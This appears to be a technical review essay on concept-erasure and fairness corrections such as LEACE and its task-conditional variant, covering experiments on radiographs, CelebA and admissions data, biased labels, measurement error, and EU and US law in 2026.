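|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, while the task-conditional version reduced it by only 0.042. Both left the tube about equally easy to recover among patients with the same diagnosis, so LEACE's larger reduction in AUROC gave no additional protection of this kind.

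Almost three quarters of the loss under LEACE came from pairs in which one patient had a tube and the other did not. Treated pneumothoraces became harder to detect than untreated ones, just as sick men became harder to distinguish from healthy women in the earlier example with normal scores. The task-conditional version was also better at distinguishing untreated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.808, which suggests that its advantage did not come only from keeping the tube as a clue to the diagnosis.

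Testing all patients together would give the wrong impression of both corrections. LEACE scores 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so its corrected vectors would seem to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. The task-conditional version scores 0.857 and would look less private than LEACE, because it is designed to keep the association between tubes and pneumothorax.

Neither method stopped a neural network from finding the tube, partly because there was little data. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, and each fit had about 100 of them available. When He and colleagues fitted the corrections on the same vectors that they released, the linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnosis groups was 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE, close to chance, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural network still reached 0.655 and 0.740.

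Two other image models gave similar results. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the performance loss that LEACE caused in the linear classifier, but the tube was slightly easier to recover among patients with the same diagnosis, by 0.025 for one model and 0.023 for the other.

### How subtraction made the tube easier to find

He and colleagues also tested the whole-sample subtraction that Weber and colleagues proposed for X-ray vectors, and found that it made the conditional problem worse. A neural network given the diagnosis recovered the tube with an AUROC of 0.877 from the raw vectors and 0.944 from the corrected ones. With the other two image models, the AUROC rose from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946.

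The factor model explains how this can happen. Let z be the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, subtracting (A + BΓ)x removes the direct effect Ax but adds −BΓx. B is the effect of pneumothorax on the vector, and Γ is 0.77, so the correction shifts the vector of every patient with a tube by 77 per cent of that effect, in the direction of a patient without pneumothorax. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can use this shift, along with any nonlinear traces of the tube that the subtraction left, to infer whether the patient has a tube.

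A fixed projection computes the corrected vector from y alone, so it cannot add information about x. Subtraction also uses the true x, so its result can reveal more about x than y does. The confound leakage described earlier arises for the same reason.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The radiographs provide only one association, and it is unusually strong. To test associations of different strengths, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the characteristic to hide. Few of these attributes are sensitive. The size of the difference g in task rates ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was at most about 0.11 in two thirds of the pairs.

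After LEACE was applied to vectors from four general-purpose image models, attackers could still recover the hidden attribute among faces with the same task label, with average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900. LEACE had removed less than a tenth of the attackers' original advantage over chance. The remaining information was mostly nonlinear, as linear attackers that were not given the task label reached only 0.538 to 0.554.

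Before the main experiment, He and colleagues predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the accuracy lost on pairs of faces that differ in the hidden attribute, but the test did not confirm this. The average loss for a linear classifier fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, with p-values of 0.014–0.039 for the four image models. Correcting for twelve tests raised the p-values to 0.056–0.109, above the 0.05 limit set in advance. A flaw in the analysis plan also made 644 of the 1,000 bootstrap resamples unusable for this test.

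As expected from theory, the method avoided about two thirds of the loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. In the weakest third, it made the loss very slightly larger, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. An average over all 85 pairs was therefore a demanding test of a method designed for strong associations. The task-conditional version did not make the hidden attribute noticeably easier to recover within task labels in any of the four models, which matched a second prediction.

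The loss of performance from LEACE can also be estimated before applying it. The calculation with normal scores that gave the AUROCs of 80 and 98 per cent in the earlier example needs only the association g and the classifier's accuracy within each group. Applied to the raw vectors, it predicted the loss on pairs that differ in the hidden attribute with an average error of about 0.003, and it explained 92 to 96 per cent of the variation across CelebA pairs. For the radiographs, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128. It greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, because they can use nonlinear signals that LEACE leaves in place.

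### Nonlinear erasers

Several recent methods are designed to remove nonlinear information as well. They require x when they are fitted but not when they are applied to new people. The goal is to make the corrected vector independent of x over the whole population, as demographic parity requires.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also use a projection, but train it to make the groups' whole distributions match instead of only their averages. They measure the mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy. With the kernel they use, its true value is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information. A projection with the chosen number of dimensions may not be able to make the distributions match.

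*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* trains a series of nonlinear transformations, each of which reduces a kernel-based measure of dependence on x. With suitable kernels, this measure is zero only under full independence, but training minimizes an estimate from a finite sample. One experiment removed dialect from vectors of tweets while trying to keep their sentiment. The loss of accuracy grew as the data became more skewed. In the most skewed version, 80 per cent of happy tweets and 20 per cent of sad tweets were in African-American English. The paper attributes the growing loss to biased estimates of dependence. But even perfect estimates would not remove the loss, because sentiment predicts dialect in skewed data, so a vector independent of dialect cannot predict sentiment perfectly.

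The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to compress y into a code that is independent of x, and a decoder to reconstruct y from the code and x together. If both work perfectly, the code keeps all the information in y that x does not provide. On BERT vectors of biographies, the method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56 per cent, close to chance, while a classifier could still predict profession with about 74 per cent accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator's accuracy for profession was 56 per cent, or 61 per cent if it used the profession labels during training.

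This guarantee assumes that the content to keep is independent of x, which rules out the correlated case. The paper simulates violations of this assumption. As one hidden factor became more strongly correlated with the attribute, the attribute stayed hidden, but the factor became steadily harder to recover from the code. Factors unrelated to the attribute survived almost intact. A better nonlinear eraser of this kind therefore does not solve confounding. Like whole-sample regression, it removes permissible signal because it is designed to make the code independent of x across everyone.

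### When the recorded attribute is wrong

All these methods need x in the fitting data, and subtraction needs it for new people too. Records of race or sex contain errors. Suppose the record is x* = x + v, where v is random error unrelated to everything else. Its *reliability* is

λ = Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(v)),

the share of the variance in the record that is real. If there is no confounding, regressing y on x* gives a slope of λA, because the errors increase the variance of the predictor but not its covariance with y. Subtracting λAx* leaves

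Cov(y − λAx*, x) = A Var(x) − λA Var(x) = (1 − λ)A Var(x).

A fraction 1 − λ of the protected component's covariance with the true attribute therefore remains. The covariance with the recorded attribute is zero, so checking against the same records would not reveal the problem.

For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the error must be related to x, because a man can only be misrecorded as a woman and a woman only as a man. The result still holds if λ is the squared correlation between the record and the truth and the errors are unrelated to y among people of the same sex. Suppose half of the patients are men and the records are wrong for 5 per cent of each sex. The correlation is then 0.9, so λ is 0.81 and 19 per cent of the covariance remains.

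With confounding, whole-sample regression leaves the same share of the larger covariance (A + BΓ)Var(x). Measurement error affects within-group regression more, as in the simulated sibling pairs described earlier. In the two-coordinate example, an error variance of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.8 over the whole sample but 0.75 within large, perfectly matched groups, so a quarter of the conditional covariance would remain there.

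Projection is much less sensitive to such errors, which shrink the covariance between y and the record but do not change its direction. LEACE depends only on the direction. With the 5 per cent error rate, every entry of Σ_yx shrinks by a tenth, and LEACE still removes the right direction if the sample is large enough. The same is true of task-conditional LEACE if the errors are unrelated to y among patients with the same sex and diagnosis. Errors that depend on the patient's appearance or illness would change the direction, as might happen if staff guess patients' race and are wrong more often for patients with certain features.

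### When the attribute is only a prediction

Sometimes an analyst has only a prediction of x, perhaps from surnames and postcodes. Suppose the prediction is the average of x among people with the same surname and postcode, and that surname and postcode are related to y only through x. Without confounding, the regression then gives the correct slope A. But the prediction varies less than x, so subtracting A times the prediction removes too little. The share of the covariance that remains is again 1 − λ, where λ is now the share of the variance in x that the prediction explains. If the prediction explains 40 per cent of the variance, 60 per cent of the covariance remains.

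If the prediction of x instead comes from a linear regression of x on y, then regressing y on the prediction and subtracting the fitted part is LEACE, which leaves no overall covariance between x and the corrected y. Fitting the regression of x on y requires true values of x for at least some people.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, consider the case in which x is not recorded for anyone. They assume that some features have a different distribution in each protected group. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each person's probability of belonging to each group and re-estimating the groups' distributions. They then regress all the features on these probabilities and keep the residuals.

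The algorithm may find groups that differ in something other than the protected attribute. If severity separates patients more clearly than sex does, the estimated groups may be mild and severe cases, and the residuals will lose the permissible signal and keep the protected one. For a yes-or-no outcome, one of Lin and Booth's options is to choose the candidate grouping whose groups have the most similar average outcomes, but a random grouping would also do well by that standard. Checking whether the estimated groups correspond to the protected attribute requires a sample of people for whom that attribute is known.

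## Choosing which correlation to remove

Whole-sample regression removes BΓx, the part of a group difference that runs through the permissible attribute z, while within-group regression aims to keep it. Whether to keep it depends on what caused the group difference in z and on whether the data measure z fairly.

### Explainable differences

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argue in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) that a correction should remove only the part of a gap that other attributes cannot explain. They imagine a university with two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex.

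| | Medicine | Computer science | Both programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women applying | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Men applying | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Women accepted | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Men accepted | 25% | 45% | 41% |

The overall gap is 22 percentage points. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if each programme accepted men and women at the same rate, set at the average of its male and female rates. That average is 20 per cent for medicine and 40 per cent for computer science, so 36 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women would get in. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are "bad" discrimination.

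The factor model gives the same split if y is the chance of acceptance, x is sex and z is the programme. Within a programme, being male adds 10 percentage points, so A is 10. Applying to computer science adds 20, so B is 20, and Γ is 0.6 because 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women apply there. BΓ is therefore 12, and A + BΓ is 22. Subtracting all 22 points from the men's rate in each programme would equalize the overall rates but put men 12 points behind women in both programmes, which Žliobaitė and colleagues call reverse discrimination.

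This argument works only with the right value of B. The university's actual acceptance rates, with both sexes pooled, are 17 and 43 per cent, which would raise B to 26 and the explainable gap to 15.6 points. But medicine's pooled rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university treats worse, so some of the bias against women would be counted as a difference between programmes. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call such a change in the influence of an associated feature "induced discrimination". The same problem arose in Yang and Dobbie's example, where leaving race out of the model inflated the coefficient on a criminal record.

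Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of explanatory attributes to the law or to experts in the field. They suggest that being a wife or a husband is too close in meaning to gender to justify a pay gap, but that working hours may justify one. In the census data they use, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. At equal hourly pay, the men would have earned 16 per cent more than the women, but their average income was 2.8 times as high. Someone who accepts working hours as permissible should therefore still attribute little of this gap to them.

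### Resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) makes a causal version of the argument. It defines a *resolving variable* as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if the protected attribute affects it along any path that no resolving variable blocks.

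The "skeptic viewpoint" treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it. The "benevolent viewpoint" allows every path except those through a specified proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home.

One of their worked examples has the same equations as the factor model. Let a score be s = λ_z z + λ_y y + λ_x x, and let z be resolving. To block the path through z, they replace z with random values that have the same distribution but no connection to x. The remaining effect of x on the score is λ_y A + λ_x. Setting it to zero gives λ_x = −λ_y A, so

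s = λ_z z + λ_y(y − Ax).

This is the subtraction that Bower and colleagues propose. If x influences z and nobody accepts z as resolving, the same reasoning gives

s = λ_z(z − Γx) + λ_y(y − (A + BΓ)x),

which uses the residuals from whole-sample regression. The two corrections thus follow from one rule with different lists of resolving variables.

If the score can't use x, the only general solution in their example is λ_y = 0, which discards y and all its information about z. Projection had the same effect on a representation with one coordinate. With several coordinates, choosing weights that make the direct effects cancel can avoid this loss.

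The rule applies only to effects of x. In the earlier example, region explains the correlation between religion and schooling, so the rule allows a decision to depend on schooling even if schooling has not been designated a resolving variable. Whole-sample regression would still remove the correlation.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that one cannot always tell from data whether a predictor is acceptable, even after the resolving variables are chosen. They construct two worlds with identical data. In one, x influences a feature, that feature alone influences the outcome, and the best predictor is the feature. In the other, x influences the outcome directly, and the best predictor adds x to a second feature, which gives the same predictions. If the first feature is resolving, the predictor is acceptable in the first world and discriminatory in the second.

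### Reasons to remove the permissible part

People who want to remove BΓx may believe that the groups do not really differ in z and only appear to because the measurements are biased. Or they may accept that the groups differ but regard the difference as the result of injustice.

The first is a claim about facts. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the "construct space" of attributes that a decision should depend on from the "observed space" of measurements. For example, a college might care about an applicant's grit but have only a survey score for it. Under one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate. Under another, "we're all equal", the groups have similar true attributes, so any large measured difference comes from the measurement.

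Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect these worldviews to definitions of parity. They object to any model whose outputs differ between groups by more than the true attribute does. Avoiding such a gap requires demographic parity if the groups are truly equal, while the same objection motivates equalized odds if the recorded outcomes are accurate. They think neither worldview is likely to hold exactly, and also define intermediate ones with a parameter for how biased the data are.

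Johndrow and Lum start by assuming that all races reoffend at the same rate. This is a version of "we're all equal", under which Γ is zero and the two corrections agree. Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that disputes over definitions of fairness are often disagreements over such assumptions about how much structural discrimination distorts the measurements.

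Better measurements would not settle the second claim. Two people can agree that one group has weaker exam results because it had worse schools but still disagree about whether a university should make up for it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that European law aims to level the playing field and that reproducing existing differences works against that aim. Their main example is the algorithm that set English A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results, which lowered the grades of strong pupils at historically weak schools. Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils were more likely to attend the large state schools where the algorithm lowered grades. Someone who regarded a school's record as a permissible attribute would have found nothing to correct.

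They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. By their count, 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review are bias preserving, including equalized odds. Demographic parity is not, and neither is conditional parity given an attribute that someone has explicitly chosen. The recidivism experiment grouped defendants by recorded reoffending, so its aim was bias preserving. The same algorithm need not have that aim if the groups are chosen on other grounds.

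Wachter and colleagues don't recommend equalizing everything. They warn that lending at equal rates to groups with unequal salaries could bankrupt borrowers in the poorer group and deepen the inequality. They also warn that developers may condition on whichever attributes make their system look best, so they want developers to publish these choices.

The case for keeping BΓx is strongest when the decision is about meeting a present need. A severely ill man needs treatment whatever made him ill, and lowering his score because men are sicker on average would harm him. The case for removing BΓx is stronger when the score is used to distribute opportunities and past discrimination explains much of the difference in z between groups. Even then, subtraction is crude because it makes the same adjustment for every member of a group, including those the discrimination never affected.

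### A comparison on seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues measured the drawbacks of each choice by comparing ordinary models with models whose representations had nearly the same distribution in every group, either overall or among people with the same label. Five tasks used tabular data and two used chest X-rays. To create large differences between groups, they removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The table gives averages over three training runs with the strongest corrections. The equalized-odds gap measures how far error rates differ between groups.

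| Task | AUROC: none | AUROC: overall | AUROC: conditional | Odds gap: none | Odds gap: overall | Odds gap: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
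| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the tabular data, the overall correction lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, while the conditional one lowered it by at most 0.03. The conditional correction also reduced the odds gap on every task except Communities and Crime, where one of the groups it had to align contained fewer than 80 examples.

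Demographic parity makes some error unavoidable when a condition is more common in one group than in the other. If a model flags the same share p of both groups, and the condition's prevalence is π₀ in one group and π₁ in the other, the model's error rates in the two groups are at least |p − π₀| and |p − π₁|. These add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|. For example, if 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women have a disease, the two error rates total at least 40 percentage points, however good the scans are.

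The overall correction narrowed the odds gap on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks, so it does not always widen the gap. One possible reason, based on the factor model, is that whole-sample regression changes the conditional covariance from A Var(x | z) to −BΓ Var(x | z), which is an improvement for any coordinate where BΓ is smaller in size than A. The X-ray corrections were also incomplete, since classifiers could still recover the protected attribute with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64.

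Conditional invariance has another advantage when populations change. If a disease becomes more common among men but looks the same on their scans, representations that match between the sexes within each diagnosis still match, while those that matched overall no longer do. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal rates, then widened the difference in the test data. The gap in flagging rates rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with the overall correction, while the odds gap stayed small with the conditional correction, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after. A correction that subtracts only Ax is also unaffected by a change in Γ.

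Parikh and colleagues also object that conditional invariance gives the same vector to patients whose illness differs in severity, and that it conflicts with *calibration*, the requirement that a given score imply the same risk in every group. Suppose a score is three times as common among sick people as among healthy ones, for both sexes. With the disease rates above, a man with that score has an 82 per cent chance of being ill, and a woman 43 per cent. On Adult, the share of positive predictions that were correct differed between groups by 0.18 without correction and by 0.40 with the conditional correction, although the overall correction raised the difference further, to 0.49.

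A model can also satisfy conditional invariance by "levelling down", that is, by making worse predictions for the group it served better without improving them for the other. Parikh and colleagues still see no reason to prefer overall invariance.

That conclusion depends on the labels, because all these accuracy and error figures measure predictions against the recorded outcome as ground truth. In Adult, that outcome is income. If employers underpay one group, a model that accurately predicts that group's pay scores well in this comparison.

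### What a biased label does to a model

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied this problem by adding a known bias to real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then added a random amount to every man's score and subtracted a random amount from every woman's. The amounts averaged b, which they varied from 0 to 2.5, so the advantage given to men averaged at most 5 points.

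They trained models to predict the altered scores from about 1,000 numbers, most of them from a general-purpose text embedding of the applicants' essays, letters, transcripts and CVs. A linear model could recover gender from these numbers with an AUROC of 0.996. As b grew, the share of women in the top fifth of predicted scores fell to almost zero, and the average true score of that group fell too.

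Making the representation independent of gender would prevent this. The added bias depends only on gender, so a model that can't detect gender can't learn that bias. But the admitted class would then have the same proportion of women as the applicant pool, even if women were better qualified on average. Isley and colleagues reject orthogonalization for this reason and don't test it.

The factor model shows what the conditional correction would do instead. Let x and z have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, as in the two-coordinate example, and suppose the label should equal z but evaluators record z − x. A model that sees only z gives it a weight of 0.5, half the correct weight, because people with high z tend to belong to the group that evaluators mark down. Similarly, Isley and colleagues warn that if women do more public service and evaluators undervalue women, a model will undervalue public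 service. Training on w, the part of z that whole-sample regression keeps, gives the correct weight of 1, but the model then ignores the real difference between the groups.

Pope and Sydnor's method would avoid both errors in this example. Regressing the label on z and x gives weights of 1 and −1, and using the average x for everyone then leaves only z. This works because z is fully observed. Isley and colleagues tried a related method that averages each applicant's predictions from male and female versions of the application. It admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than their preferred method. Even with unaltered scores, the embedding model rated the female version of an application 0.67 points above the male version. Models with richer information about applicants showed almost no such preference, so gender had apparently been a proxy for merit that the embedding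 missed. Averaging removed this proxy and so penalized women.

Removing names, pronouns and similar cues was not enough either, because a model could still predict gender from the edited applications with an AUROC of 0.81.

Their preferred method measures z directly. With the admissions staff, they wrote a rubric of 396 measures: 14 for essays, 8 for work history, 39 for letters of recommendation and 335 for academic record. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored each application on every measure, and a simple model predicted the altered scores from these measures alone. Its predictions barely changed with an applicant's apparent gender. At every level of bias, it selected the class with the most even gender balance and the highest average true score.

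The test favours the rubric, because admissions staff helped to write it and admissions officers' scores were treated as the correct answers. The result shows that explicit criteria can recover the officers' judgements from distorted labels, but not that those judgements were fair. A rubric also takes a lot of work, and biased labels can still distort the weights on its measures.

### Why a biased label makes poor comparable groups

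Algorithm 1 needs people with the same z, and a recorded outcome is a tempting substitute. Suppose the recorded score is t = z + δx, where x is 1 for men and 0 for women. A man and a woman with the same t then differ in true merit by δ, so the within-group slope of z on x is −δ and the regression estimates A − Bδ. Subtracting this gives

y − (A − Bδ)x = B(z + δx) + e = Bt + e.

The corrected representation now carries the biased score t instead of the true merit z.

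If b = 1 and we ignore random variation, a man and a woman who both have a recorded score of 14 have true scores of 13 and 15, respectively. The correction gives them the same average vector, as though they were equally qualified. Checking the covariance within the groups would not reveal the error. Task-conditional LEACE has the same weakness.

Recorded reoffending may be such a label, as Yeom and Tschantz also suspect. Rubric measures might give better groups than the contested score, provided the bias doesn't also affect the measures.

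### The law in late 2026

Subtraction uses protected data twice, once to estimate A and again to correct each person's vector. The law may treat these uses differently.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and now in force, adds Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with appropriate safeguards. Under EU data protection law, these categories include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age.

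A law that lets someone process data does not necessarily let them treat people differently. Wachter and colleagues explain that EU equality law can accept a practice that indirectly disadvantages a group if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. This roughly corresponds to calling z permissible. Changing a person's score because of their race raises a separate question of direct discrimination, for which the law allows far fewer exceptions. The data rules may also change again. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 on a further law that would open more personal data to AI training.

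American law is a greater obstacle to using x in individual decisions. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex, and subtracting Ax from an applicant's test results appears to be such an adjustment. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Isley and colleagues left gender out of their models because a real admissions model probably could not legally include it.

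Methods that use x only for fitting, such as LEACE or Pope and Sydnor's, do not need a new applicant's race or sex, but they may still be unlawful. Isley and colleagues suggest that making a representation independent of gender or race could itself count as illegal "balancing", though they also cite contrasting views.
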